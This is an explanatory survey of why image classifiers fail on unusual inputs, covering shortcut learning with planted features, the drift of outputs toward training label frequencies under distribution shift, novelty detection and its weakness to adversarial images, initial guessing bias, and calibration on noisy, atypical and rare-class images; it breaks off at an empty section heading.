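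The paper motivates the method with a picture of a horse's head on a human body, labeled "horse". Weakening the pressure to fit that label makes sense because it describes the image poorly. But the front-facing car is labeled correctly, and weaker pressure to fit its label could slow the learning of headlights. The overall accuracy figures show no such harm, but they might miss it because most test images are typical.

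### Planting an easy feature beside a hard one

These remedies don't show which feature a network lacked, since nobody has a complete list of the features in a photograph. Some researchers therefore build images from parts they control. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) placed an MNIST digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class had a zero above a car, and the other had a one above a truck. Either half alone could identify the class almost perfectly, but the digit was much easier to learn.

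Researchers trained four kinds of convolutional network, including ResNet-50, on images that were half digit and half photograph. They then randomised one half of each test image at a time, so that it no longer matched the label, and measured how well the logits separated the two classes, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score stayed at 1.00 when they randomised the photographs, but fell to between 0.50 and 0.52 when they randomised the digits. The networks had ignored the photographs, although one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

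Randomising the photographs left the distribution of logits almost unchanged. Randomising the digits shuffled the same logits between the classes, so the networks were as confident as before but wrong about half the time. For example, a truck under a zero got the output that a car under a zero normally gets. These are look-alike errors, because the prediction follows a feature present in the image and neither class takes all the predictions.

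Shah and colleagues repeated the test with inputs made of 50 numbers. The sign of one number gave the class. Each of the other 49 also gave the class, but its values fell into five bands that alternated between the classes, so a network needed several boundaries to use it. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all relied on the sign alone. When the researchers removed that number from the training data, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the bands and reached 100% accuracy, so neither network size nor a shortage of data had prevented the earlier networks from learning them.

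The networks still depended on the easy number when it was less reliable than the others. In another version, the easy number could predict the class for only 95% of inputs, while each of the others, now with seven bands, could predict it for all of them. The networks scored about 95% on new data and fell to chance when the easy number was randomised. They scored between 98% and 99.9% on the training data, so they had fitted many of the examples that the easy number left ambiguous without learning the bands.

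In these experiments, unlike in the multi-view theory, networks with different starting weights all relied on the same easy feature, so an ensemble of them also failed to use the hard ones. This could explain some of the errors that ensembles still make on real photographs.

### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for one cause of this neglect. Images that a network already classifies correctly by a common feature contribute little to learning rarer features, as in the multi-view theory.

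In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) extended the idea to features that differ in strength. They analysed a very wide network with two classes and two features whose learning is linked. Under cross-entropy with a penalty on large weights, strengthening the stronger feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one.

The main experiment with planted features used colored MNIST digits. The task was to tell digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9, with a quarter of the labels wrong, so the digit's shape could predict at most 75% of them. Color matched the label for 90% of the digits in one part of the training data, 80% in the other, and only 10% in the test data. A network trained with cross-entropy reached 91% accuracy on the training data but 24% on the test data, while one trained on grey digits reached 73% on the test data.

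The researchers then removed the digits and left only the color, still reversed. Accuracy was 9.4% and the average output entropy was 0.00, so the network was fully confident on images that contained no digit. Restoring the digit raised accuracy only to about 24%, because the evidence from color outweighed the evidence from shape.

Color was more predictive than shape in this training set, so a preference for color isn't evidence that networks prefer simple features. The experiments by Shah and colleagues are a better test of that, because their hard features were at least as reliable as the easy one.

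Pezeshki and colleagues also proposed a remedy, spectral decoupling, which penalizes large logits during training instead of large weights. A network can lower its loss on an image by becoming more confident in a feature it already uses or by learning another, and the penalty discourages the first. On the colored digits, test accuracy rose to 68%. The network still used color, and its accuracy on color alone was again 9.4%, but the entropy of its predictions there was 0.41 instead of 0.00. An even split between two classes has an entropy of 0.69.

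Suppose color adds 10 to the wrong class's logit and shape adds 2 to the right class's logit. Dividing both by any temperature leaves the wrong class with the higher logit. If a penalty during training limits color's contribution to 1.5, the right class has the higher logit. Limiting confidence during training can therefore correct a prediction that temperature scaling can't, provided the network has learned the other feature. The accuracy figures may be too high, because the researchers used the test data to choose the settings for every method.

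### Results from larger and pretrained networks

In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether features learned in earlier training protect against such shortcuts. They laid one of ten textures over each CIFAR-10 photograph and varied how often the texture matched the class. They trained a simple classifier on features from fixed networks, most of them pretrained, including the large image models DINOv2 and OpenCLIP. In the test images, the texture belonged to a different class from the object.

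| Texture matches class in training | Predicts the object's class | Predicts the texture's class | Accuracy with texture removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 57% | 5% | 66% |
| 75% | 45% | 29% | 63% |
| 100% | 11% | 86% | 36% |

Pretraining didn't prevent the failure when the texture was perfectly reliable. But when the texture matched 75% of the time, the classifiers still chose the object more often than the texture, so the extreme 2020 result doesn't apply to every partly reliable shortcut.

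In the bottom row, with ten classes, over 96% of the errors went to the class of the texture in the image. This suggests look-alike errors rather than a single dominant class, which would have produced errors unrelated to the texture.

A companion experiment on textured digits gives enough data to estimate confidence. With perfectly reliable textures, accuracy on conflicting images was 0.5%, and 97.5% of predictions followed the texture. The paper reports a score of 2.93, which is the sum of the error rate, the share of texture predictions and the calibration error. Subtracting the first two leaves a calibration error of 0.96. Since almost every prediction was wrong, the mean confidence must also have been about 0.96.

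The amount of training data also affects which features a network learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The length of a description is the number of bits needed to state a rule plus the number needed to correct its predictions on all N examples. Suppose a color rule takes 100 bits to state and 0.5 bits per example to correct, while a shape rule takes 1,100 bits to state and 0.1 bits per example to correct. The color rule gives the shorter description when N is below 2,500, and the shape rule does when N is larger.

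The researchers trained networks on digits with a planted color and a planted watermark. With more data, networks switched from using color to using shape in some settings, but in others they switched from shape to watermarks that were useful only in the training environments. Across settings, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. This theory gives no reason for networks to switch, however much data they have, if the harder feature is no more predictive than the easy one, as in the digit-and-photograph images. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining could make complex rules easier to learn.

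Controlling confidence may not be enough to remove a shortcut. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) proved for linear networks trained with squared error that features of larger groups keep more influence after training. Suppose one group makes up 45% of the data and another 5%, with equally strong features at right angles to each other. If the variance within groups is 1, the trained weights on the two features are 0.31 and 0.05. If the variance is 0.001, the weights are almost equal, at 0.998 and 0.98. The imbalance depends on variation within groups, and they showed that it can persist when spectral decoupling is used to control confidence.

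Which network designs rely most on shortcuts seems to depend on the kind of shortcut. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (2025) reports that vision transformers relied most on planted shortcuts in four image data sets and convolutional networks least. In one of the digit experiments by Park and colleagues, however, a small attention-based network classified 48% of conflicting images correctly after early training with perfectly matched textures, while a small convolutional network classified only 3% correctly.

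*Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) provides related evidence for language models. The loss on a piece of text drops once the model recognises something easy, such as a familiar phrase, even if it hasn't learned features that depend on meaning. Training more often on difficult examples lowered the model's validation loss.

### From planted features to photographs

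Because the researchers choose the features, these experiments can establish cause. If randomising the digit destroys performance and randomising the photograph has no effect, the network relied on the digit. Training without the easy feature also shows whether the network could have learned the other one.

The same control makes it hard to tell how many natural images behave this way. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that researchers turned to partly artificial images because "feature" has no general, rigorous definition. A photograph doesn't divide into an upper half with one feature and a lower half with another, and few natural features predict a class perfectly. Shah and colleagues only conjecture that their findings hold more widely, and Park and colleagues say their textures don't represent shortcuts that occur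 naturally in CIFAR-10.

A network's preference for simple patterns may also cause harm without obvious shortcuts. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that this preference can disadvantage some groups even in balanced data, if those groups are more complex for the network than others.

Pezeshki and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 to classify celebrities' hair as blond or dark in unaltered photographs. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training set. The network classified 95% of all test images correctly, but only 40% of those in its worst group, the blond men. Spectral decoupling, with settings tuned separately for each class, raised accuracy on blond men to 83% and lowered overall accuracy to 92%. The network could therefore learn to classify most blond men correctly from the existing photographs. But the link between hair color and gender occurred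 naturally in the data, so this experiment can't isolate the visual features behind the original errors as the digit experiments can.

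## Experiments that move inputs away from the training data by degrees

Researchers can control how far a test image lies from the training data, for example by adding noise in steps, even when they can't isolate the features in the image. Kang, Setlur and colleagues used such shifts in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) and found that networks' outputs tend to approach a constant as inputs become less familiar. This constant is often close to the optimal constant solution, which is the fixed output that minimizes average training loss. For cross-entropy, that output is the training label frequencies.

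### Measuring the approach to a constant

The researchers trained networks on eight data sets and tested each network on data that differed from its training set:

| Training data | Shifted test data |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | The same classes with artificial corruptions (CIFAR-10-C) |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Artistic renditions; sketches |
| OfficeHome, product images | Photographs, clip art and art of the same classes |
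| Two BREEDS sets, one of living things and one of objects | Other subclasses of the same classes |
| Amazon reviews | Reviews by other users |
| Skin lesion images | Images of patients from other countries |
| UTKFace, faces labeled with age | Blurred faces |

A separate, simple classifier, trained to tell training inputs from shifted ones, measures the size of each shift. The shift score is the average probability this classifier gives to the correct answer on the shifted inputs. The score is 0.5 when the classifier can't tell the two sets apart and 1 when it separates them perfectly.

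This score measures how distinguishable the new inputs are from the training data, but distinguishable inputs are not always difficult. Suppose front views make up 5% of a million training photographs of cars, and the test set contains only front views. The score could then reach 0.95, although the network has trained on 50,000 such images. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but report that the score predicted well how the networks generalised on their data sets.

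They measured how far a classifier's outputs were from the constant with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are equal:

D = (1/N) Σᵢ Σ꜀ pᵢ(c) ln[pᵢ(c) / q(c)]

Here pᵢ(c) is the probability the network gives to class c on input i, q(c) is the frequency of class c in the training data, and N is the number of test inputs. The distance D fell as the shift score rose. The trend held for images and text, for convolutional networks and transformers, and for two other loss functions, each with its own version of the distance.

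The formula computes a distance for each input and then averages the distances. The paper's introductory plots do something different. They show the average output for MNIST sixes rotated by increasing angles and for CIFAR-10 cars under increasing noise. The two calculations give different answers for the batch of 100 images described earlier, with ten balanced classes:

| Output on each image | Distance of the average output | Average distance of the outputs |
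|---|---|---|
| 0.99 on a wrong class, evenly used | 0 | 2.2 |
| 0.99 on cat | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 on every class | 0 | 0 |

The plots alone are therefore compatible with confident errors scattered over all the classes. The fall in D rules this out, because D stays high if the individual outputs stay confident, whichever classes they favor.

But the distance can fall without the outputs reaching the constant. With ten balanced classes, an output with 0.7 on one class and the rest spread evenly has a distance of 1.0. That is more than half of the way from near-certainty to an even spread, yet one class is still much more probable than the others, and it may be the wrong one. The Amazon result is also weaker than the others because the researchers kept only the shifted reviews that the network misclassified, to make the shift larger. Networks tend to be less confident on their errors even without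 any shift.

### Why the bias terms take over

Each layer of a network multiplies its input, a list of numbers called a representation, by a matrix of weights W and then adds constants called bias terms. After training, W responds strongly to only a few directions, and representations of training inputs mostly lie along them. For example, suppose a layer responds only to the first two of three numbers and copies them:

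| Input | Representation | Length | After the weights | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | (3, 1, 0.5) | 3.2 | (3, 1) | 3.2 |
| Unfamiliar | (0.3, 0.2, 3) | 3.0 | (0.3, 0.2) | 0.4 |

The representations of the familiar and unfamiliar inputs are about equally long, but the unfamiliar one points mostly in a direction that the weights map close to zero. Little of its signal passes through the layer, and later layers can shrink it further. The bias terms don't depend on the input, so their share of the output grows. In the ReLU theorem about inputs multiplied by ever larger factors, by contrast, the signal grows without limit.

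Kang and colleagues checked each step on networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the later layers, the signal after multiplication by the weights shrank as rotation or noise increased. The share of each representation that lay along the weights' main directions also fell. The researchers then calculated the network's output with the signal at a late layer set to zero, leaving only the bias terms, and the result closely matched the optimal constant solution. A larger network trained on ImageNet showed similar trends on sketches and renditions.

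When the classes are balanced, a simpler explanation for even predictions is that all the logits shrink toward zero, which makes softmax give every class the same probability whatever the bias terms are. Two of the other loss functions help to rule this out. Some networks predicted a mean and a standard deviation for a numerical target. Their optimal constant has a large standard deviation, since a prediction that ignores the input should be uncertain. The predicted standard deviation grew as the inputs shifted further, whereas shrinking outputs would have reduced it.

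Other networks predicted the reward for each possible decision about a CIFAR-10 image. Choosing the correct class earned 1 point, choosing a wrong class lost 4, and abstaining earned 0. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for choosing any one class is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5. As the researchers added noise to images of cars, the predictions approached −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, and the system abstained more often. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained under the same reward rules, because abstaining was never the correct label in its training data.

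The paper's theory is narrower, covering only two-class ReLU networks trained by gradient descent with very small steps. In deep and wide networks of this kind, each layer's weights respond almost only to a single direction, so an input has to match that direction at every layer to keep a strong signal. The measurements support the hypothesis that real unfamiliar inputs miss those directions.

In theory, the match with the label frequencies depends on the hardest training examples, those the network classifies by the smallest margin. In a network with one bias term at the end, that term is proportional to the sum of these examples' labels (+1 or −1). If 95% of all training examples belong to one class but only 60% of the hardest ones do, the bias term will favor that class less than you would expect from the full data.

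### A fallback that looks like certainty

The optimal constant solution has low confidence when the classes are balanced, but it can have high confidence when they are not. Suppose 95% of a classifier's training labels are "car" and 5% are "cat". The constant output is then 0.95 for car and 0.05 for cat. A network that loses all the evidence in a photograph of a cat and falls back on this output labels the cat a car with 0.95 confidence.

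The bias terms that produce this output put the logit for car ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 above the logit for cat. If the features of a typical cat add 8 to the logit for cat, and the features of a typical car add 8 to the logit for car, weakening the evidence has very different effects on the two classes:

| Share of the evidence left | Photograph of a cat: probability of cat | Photograph of a car: probability of car |
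|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.994 | 0.99998 |
| 50% | 0.74 | 0.999 |
| 25% | 0.28 | 0.993 |
| 0% | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The prediction for the cat changes to "car" once less than 37% of the evidence remains, while the prediction for the car never changes. On a mixed batch of badly degraded photographs, the network predicts "car" every time with a confidence of 0.95. It detects almost no features in these photographs, although the outputs alone could suggest that it detects car features in all of them. If the training labels were split 99 to 1, the confidence of this fallback prediction would be 0.99.

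Standard checks can miss this failure. Suppose a network labels every degraded photograph a car with 0.95 confidence. If 95% of the photographs do show cars, the network is right 95% of the time and perfectly calibrated. Its accuracy falls to 50% if half of them show cats, but its confidence stays at 0.95.

The KL distance is also a poor guide here. An output of 0.999 for car is only 0.05 from the constant, so the distance makes it hard to tell a network that is nearly certain of car from one that has fallen back on the label frequencies. An output certain of cat is 3.0 away, so adding cats to a test set raises an accurate network's average distance even if the images are no stranger than before. Kang and colleagues note that their distance is informative only when the test sets being compared have similar label frequencies.

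A better test is to change the class frequencies in the training data and retrain. If the original predictions reflected how often each label appeared in training, a network trained on 95% cats should predict "cat" for the same degraded photographs. If it still predicts "car", the cause is something else, such as a pattern in the degraded images that resembles a car feature.

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, ran a related experiment on undegraded images. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on fixed ResNet-18 features and removed most of the training images from two classes. The network recognised 77% of test images from these classes when trained on all their images, 48% when trained on 10% of them, and 9% when trained on 2%. At 2%, an ordinary class had 50 times as many training images as a rare one, which corresponds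 to a difference of 3.9 between logits. The label frequencies may not account for the whole drop, because having fewer images also gives the network less chance to learn the rare classes' features.

Correcting the logits helps to separate the two causes. The correction subtracts the logarithm of each class's training frequency and adds the logarithm of its test frequency. If the test set has as many cats as cars, this turns the fallback output of (0.95, 0.05) into an even split, which better represents a lack of evidence. Kalita and Singh applied the correction to networks trained on retinal scans, where one condition, drusen, made up 8% of the training labels but a quarter of the test set. The networks then recognised 53% of drusen scans on average, up from 14%. They had therefore learned something about drusen that the label frequencies had hidden in their uncorrected outputs.

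Skewed labels also change the fallback of the system that can abstain. With the same rewards and a 95-to-5 split, always answering "car" earns an average of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.75 points, more than abstaining earns, so the system falls back to "car". The penalty for a wrong answer would have to exceed 19 points to make abstention the default.

### Inputs that strengthen the signal

Kang and colleagues found exceptions in which unfamiliar inputs moved the outputs away from the constant. One involved adversarial images, which are altered slightly to mislead a network. The fast gradient sign method makes them by raising or lowering each pixel by the same small amount, whichever increases the loss. On MNIST, the altered digits were unfamiliar by the shift score, but the network's outputs on them were farther from the constant than its outputs on ordinary digits. Their representations were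 also larger at every layer. This is probably because the attack pushes representations toward the directions the weights respond to, while rotation and random noise usually push them away.

Kalita and Singh attacked 14 CIFAR-10 networks with a stronger method that takes repeated small steps and changes each pixel by at most 3% of its range. The networks were then more confident on a randomly chosen attacked image than on a randomly chosen clean one about 98% of the time.

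The other exception, which involved no attacker, was a network trained to predict age from UTKFace portraits. Its predictions moved toward the network's constant when the researchers blurred the faces, but away from it when they added impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values. The noise made the representations larger and the predicted ages higher. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. If so, a corruption can add a learned feature as well as remove one, and the shift score can't distinguish these cases.

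### Missing features and ignored features

Novelty detection is the task of flagging inputs from classes absent from training. A simple and competitive detector flags an input when its largest logit is low. Dietterich and Guyer proposed the familiarity hypothesis, which says that such detectors work by responding to the absence of familiar features and don't recognise new ones. For example, a network trained on cars, cats and boats would give a giraffe a low largest logit because the giraffe has few features of those classes, even if the network has no detector for long necks.

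A car half hidden behind a wall also lacks familiar features, so the same detector may flag it as a new kind of object. Dietterich and Guyer investigated occlusion as a weakness of this approach because it can cause false alarms. Similarly, if the front-facing car's headlights were not evidence for any other class, the hypothesis would predict a low largest logit and an output close to the fallback.

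However, the largest logit may stay high if the headlights look like a cat's eyes. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls the corresponding problem for new classes the "familiarity trap", in which a network tends to confuse them with similar familiar classes at high confidence. The paper grades novelty by the number of steps between classes in a hierarchy of labels. The new classes fewest steps from a familiar class are the most likely to be mistaken for it because of a resemblance. This is consistent with outputs approaching a constant as inputs move away from the training data, since the most distant inputs share the fewest features with any training class.

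Dietterich and Guyer also predicted that an attacker could easily raise at least one logit and so hide a new object from the detector. Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2023), in *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*, tested this on a network trained on 20 classes of small photographs, using 180 other classes as the new ones. Attacks with the fast gradient sign method could push the median largest logit above the 99th percentile of its original values, but not below the 1st. An attacker has to raise only one logit to make an image look familiar, but has to lower all the high ones to make it look new.

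Raising the logits did little harm when the attack changed both known and new images, because both sets of scores rose and kept their order. When it changed only the new images, the detector almost always ranked them as more familiar than the known ones. An attack with repeated steps reduced the detector's chance of correctly ranking a random pair of one known and one new image from 83% to 1%.

*COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) gives a different account of what the detector misses. Under its attenuation hypothesis, the network's last representation may well contain new features, but the final weights suppress them. Each class's logit is a weighted sum of features, and most of a class's weights are close to zero, since a feature that helps to identify birds should have little influence on the score for cars. These small weights improve accuracy on known classes but discard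 evidence that an input is new.

Suppose the weights for car are 1 on the wheels feature and 0.05 on the feathers feature. An ordinary car with wheels at 5 and feathers at 0 gets a logit of 5. A toy bird on wheels, with wheels at 4 and feathers at 10, gets a logit of 4 + 0.5 = 4.5. The logits are similar even though the representations differ greatly. COSTARR, Rabinowitz and colleagues' detector, therefore compares an input with the average training example of its predicted class before and after applying the weights.

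For one ImageNet class, the average logit was 8.96 for 40 known images and 8.14 for new images that the network assigned to the class with high confidence. The average COSTARR scores were further apart, at 0.65 and 0.37. These results fit the hypothesis, but they concern the most confident mistakes, which the logit is bound to detect poorly.

The attenuation hypothesis partly explains the familiarity hypothesis, because a detector that uses only weighted features can't respond to features whose weights are near zero. It also fits Kang and colleagues' mechanism, in which unfamiliar representations point in directions that have little effect once multiplied by the weights. The two accounts differ over the size of the leftover signal. In Kang and colleagues' account, the signal fades and the bias terms dominate the output. Rabinowitz and colleagues point out that a large enough feature can make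 up for a small weight, giving an unknown input a high logit.

Representations often shrink on unknown inputs, but not always. According to Rabinowitz and colleagues, some researchers found smaller representations for unknown inputs and others found larger ones. In at least one comparison, some known classes had smaller representations than the unknown classes and others had larger ones. A network may therefore need a separate test before anyone relies on it to fall back to the label frequencies.

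### A favored class before training

An untrained network can already favor one class. In *Initial Guessing Bias*, Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2024) gave photographs of dogs and cats to small convolutional networks with random weights and zero biases. Some networks used tanh, a function with values between −1 and 1, and averaged neighbouring values. These usually split the photographs about evenly between the two classes. The others used ReLUs and max pooling, which keeps only the largest of neighbouring values. These most often assigned nearly all the photographs to one class, and the random weights determined which one.

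A ReLU network can favour one class on almost every input because ReLU outputs are never negative, so each hidden unit has a positive average across inputs. The last layer combines these averages with random weights, which gives each class score its own fixed offset. Suppose the score for dog averages 0.8 across photographs, the score for cat averages −0.3, and each varies with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the variations are independent and normally distributed, dog has the higher score for 99.5% of the photographs. With tanh, the outputs are as often negative as positive on centred data, so the offsets are close to zero.

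Max pooling increases the bias because it keeps the larger values and so raises the averages. Failing to center pixel values around zero has a similar effect, because the inputs themselves then have a nonzero average. Depth amplifies the bias but can't create it. For random inputs and very wide ReLU networks, the theory implies that the favored of two classes receives a median of about 68% of predictions with one hidden layer and about 96% with ten.

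These shares count predictions regardless of confidence, so an untrained network can predict the same class for every input while giving it only slightly more probability than the other classes.

Training has to remove most of this bias before a network can become accurate on balanced data. Francazi and colleagues give an upper limit on accuracy:

accuracy ≤ 1 − (G − 1/k)

If a test set has ten equally common classes and a network puts 90% of its predictions in one of them, its accuracy can't exceed 20%. A network with 95% accuracy on that test set can put at most 15% of its predictions in any class, so little of its initial bias toward one class can remain there. In the experiments, training took longer to remove a stronger bias, which delayed the rise in accuracy. A network whose training stops early may therefore keep some of its initial bias.

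The limit applies only to the data used to measure accuracy, so a network could still favor one class on inputs far from the training data. But when Kang and colleagues removed the input signal from trained networks, the remaining constants gave outputs close to the training label frequencies. In those networks, at least, training had replaced an arbitrary preference with one that reflected the labels.

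The same bias can appear when developers attach a new final layer with random weights to a pretrained network. The earlier layers have learned useful features, but the new layer can assign most inputs to one class until further training corrects the bias.

### Confident errors and wide prediction sets under noise

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about what noise does to a classifier's output. Kalita and Singh tested the 14 CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10-C, which contains 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths, and found that confidence exceeded accuracy most under noise. Across the four kinds of noise, the average gap was 38 percentage points. Even if accuracy had fallen to the chance level of 10%, a gap of that size would put mean confidence at 48%, far above the 10% given by an even spread across the ten classes.

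Kang and colleagues also used CIFAR-10-C, and their networks' outputs moved toward the constant. The two results can both be true, because one concerns the direction of change and the other compares confidence with accuracy. Suppose noise lowers mean confidence from 0.96 to 0.80 and accuracy from 0.93 to 0.42. The outputs have moved toward an even spread, but confidence has fallen much less than accuracy, so the gap between them has grown from 0.03 to 0.38.

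Kalita and Singh also found a sign that noise acts as misleading evidence. They blurred the noisy images slightly, which removes some of the noise, and checked whether the prediction held. For a random pair of one correct and one wrong prediction, this test ranked the correct one as safer 88% of the time, compared with 75% for the gap between the two highest logits. Many of the wrong predictions therefore depended on the noise itself, as the age predictions for noisy faces seem to have done. These errors are closer to look-alike errors than to a fallback on the label frequencies, although they could also produce a dominant class if the noise resembled the same class in every image.

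In *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, Sharma and Dutta (2026) studied CLIP and two similar models, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, which classify an image by comparing it with text descriptions of the classes. They had each model return a prediction set, which is a list of plausible classes, instead of a single answer. To build the list, they ranked the 1,000 ImageNet classes from most to least probable and added them in that order until the list's total probability reached a threshold. They chose the threshold so that the list would contain the correct class for 90% of ordinary photographs.

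The lists averaged between 5 and 12 classes on ordinary photographs and between 146 and 271 under the strongest Gaussian noise. If a network gave 0.99 to one class, that class alone would usually reach the threshold, so such high confidence can't be typical of these outputs.

The outputs weren't evenly spread either. If the threshold were 0.95, an evenly spread output would need a list of about 950 classes. A long list can also include one class that is far more probable than the rest. At the same threshold, an output with 0.5 on one class and the remainder spread evenly would need about 900 classes. An average of 200 could also come from a mixture of very short and very long lists. The evidence supports a broad but uneven spread on many noisy images, and the correct class was often not among the more probable ones. Under the strongest noise, SigLIP's lists contained the correct class for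 only 53% of the images.

These long lists also cannot count as a return to training label frequencies. CLIP-type models learn from image-text pairs, and the user supplies the candidate classes later, so the 1,000 classes have no training frequencies in the usual sense.

The difference between the two studies may come from the models, the number of classes or the measure. Kalita and Singh's networks were small and trained only on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and the average of 0.38 covers mild as well as severe noise. The CLIP-type models trained on large collections from many sources, and their longest lists came from the most severe noise. CLIP also spreads its probability more widely than the other two on clean images. On photographs that each model classified correctly, CLIP's lists averaged 7.3 classes, compared with about 3 for the others.

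A model can also be overconfident when its lists are long. If it gives its first choice a probability of 0.4 on noisy images but is right only 10% of the time, its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.3, even if its lists run to hundreds of classes. To compare the studies directly, researchers would need to measure both list length and the gap between confidence and accuracy on the same models and images, and count how often each class comes first.

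## Measurements on natural test images

Researchers choose the noise, blur and attacks they apply to images, so experiments with them don't show which ordinary photographs a network gets wrong. To find out, researchers use unaltered test images and look for what the badly scored ones have in common.

### Atypical inputs and rare classes

Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured an input's atypicality from the network's last representation of it, based on how probable that representation is under each class. To estimate these probabilities, they fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the training representations of each class, with the same spread for every class. Using the average distance to the five nearest training inputs as the measure instead gave broadly similar results.

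They then sorted the test inputs into fifths and computed the calibration error within each:

| Fifth of the test inputs | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most typical | 0.021 | 0.003 | 0.007 |
| Second | 0.029 | 0.005 | 0.029 |
| Third | 0.041 | 0.004 | 0.101 |
| Fourth | 0.042 | 0.009 | 0.257 |
| Most atypical | 0.078 | 0.142 | 0.371 |

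On CIFAR-10, almost all of the miscalibration is in the most atypical fifth of images. On CIFAR-100, the calibration errors of the five groups average 0.15, which is far above the error for typical images and far below the error for atypical ones. If the network was overconfident at every level of confidence, it misclassified at least 37% of the most atypical fifth of CIFAR-100 images, because mean confidence can't exceed 1. Temperature scaling lowered the calibration error in that fifth to 0.105 but raised it in the most typical fifth to 0.018, because no single temperature works well for both.

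As with the noisy images, a larger calibration error doesn't mean higher confidence. A group of images with a mean confidence of 0.7 and an accuracy of 0.5 is overconfident, and has a larger calibration error than a group with 0.95 for both.

The same paper's results for rare classes show this pattern. ImageNet-LT is a version of ImageNet in which some classes have far fewer training images than others, although all classes are equally common in the test set. For a ResNeXt-50 network, the results by class frequency were:

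| Fifth of the classes | Accuracy | Calibration error | Upper limit on mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common | 71.6% | 0.019 | 0.74 |
| Second | 59.2% | 0.032 | 0.62 |
| Third | 48.1% | 0.081 | 0.56 |
| Fourth | 30.9% | 0.171 | 0.48 |
| Rarest | 11.3% | 0.324 | 0.44 |

The last column adds the calibration error to the accuracy, which gives an upper limit on mean confidence. In the most common fifth of classes, mean confidence was also at least 0.70. From the most common to the rarest classes, accuracy fell by 60 percentage points, while these limits imply that mean confidence fell by between 26 and about 60. The growing calibration error suggests that the fall in confidence was near the lower end of that range.

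Yuksekgonul and colleagues explain that the network gives too much probability to common classes when it sees a rare one. With 1,000 classes, this bias needn't produce a single dominant class. Adding a constant to each class's logit and adjusting the temperature for atypicality raised accuracy on the rarest fifth of classes from 11% to 32%, but lowered it on the most common fifth from 72% to 63%. As with the drusen scans, the network had learned more about the rare classes than its uncorrected outputs showed.

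The paper also proves that overconfidence grows with atypicality for a two-class linear classifier. Its inputs come from a bell-shaped distribution centred on the origin, so atypical inputs are those far from the origin, where any error in the classifier's weights has a larger effect. In this model, however, distant inputs also have larger true scores, so the classifier is right about them more often. The theorem can therefore explain the growing gap between confidence and accuracy, but not the lower accuracy on atypical photographs.

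### Strange to the network or strange to people

Shao, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models*, fitted a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the features of networks trained on CIFAR-100. The test images that the networks misclassified tended to have improbable features, even though they looked much like the training images. A model fitted to the pixels instead barely separated correct predictions from wrong ones.

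High measured atypicality can be a result of a missing feature rather than its cause, which makes the measure harder to interpret. If a network doesn't use headlights as a feature, a car that shows only headlights will have an unusual representation, even if thousands of training photographs looked the same.

Saleh and colleagues avoided this problem by using photographs that people found atypical. The correct class wasn't among VGG-16's five most probable classes for 47% of these photographs, compared with 26% of ordinary-looking ones. Their examples include wrong predictions with 100% confidence. People could still name the objects, so the images contained enough evidence for the correct class.

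### One image across many networks

A single network's output on an image doesn't show whether a better network would classify it correctly. *Deconstructing Distributions* (Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) follows individual images across networks of increasing overall accuracy, mostly copies saved at different points in training. An image's accuracy profile gives the chance that a network with a given overall accuracy classifies it correctly. Its softmax profile gives the average probability that networks with that accuracy assign to each class.

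They sorted images into four types by the shape of the accuracy profile:

| Type | Accuracy on the image as networks improve |
|---|---|
| Easy | High even for poor networks |
| Hard | Low even for the best networks |
| Compatible | Close to the overall accuracy, for example 60% among networks that are 60% accurate |
| Non-monotone | Falls over part of the range, with drops that add up to more than 0.1 |

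Two images can have the same accuracy profile for different reasons, and the softmax profile helps distinguish those reasons. One photograph labeled "Dalmatian" also contains a soccer ball. Weaker networks favor the dog, while better ones also detect the ball and move probability to it, which lowers the label's probability. For some other hard images, even the best networks miss the object. They spread probability over many classes, and the correct class is often not among the top five.

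Results for a photograph of corn cobs follow a third pattern. Weak networks confidently classify it as a honeycomb, which it resembles at low resolution. As networks become more accurate on other images, the probability they give to honeycomb falls before the probability they give to corn becomes high, so their output is more spread out for a while.

The softmax profile averages the outputs of several networks, so it has the same weakness as an average over a batch of images. An even spread could mean that each network assigns high probability to a different class.

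### Images that better networks get wrong

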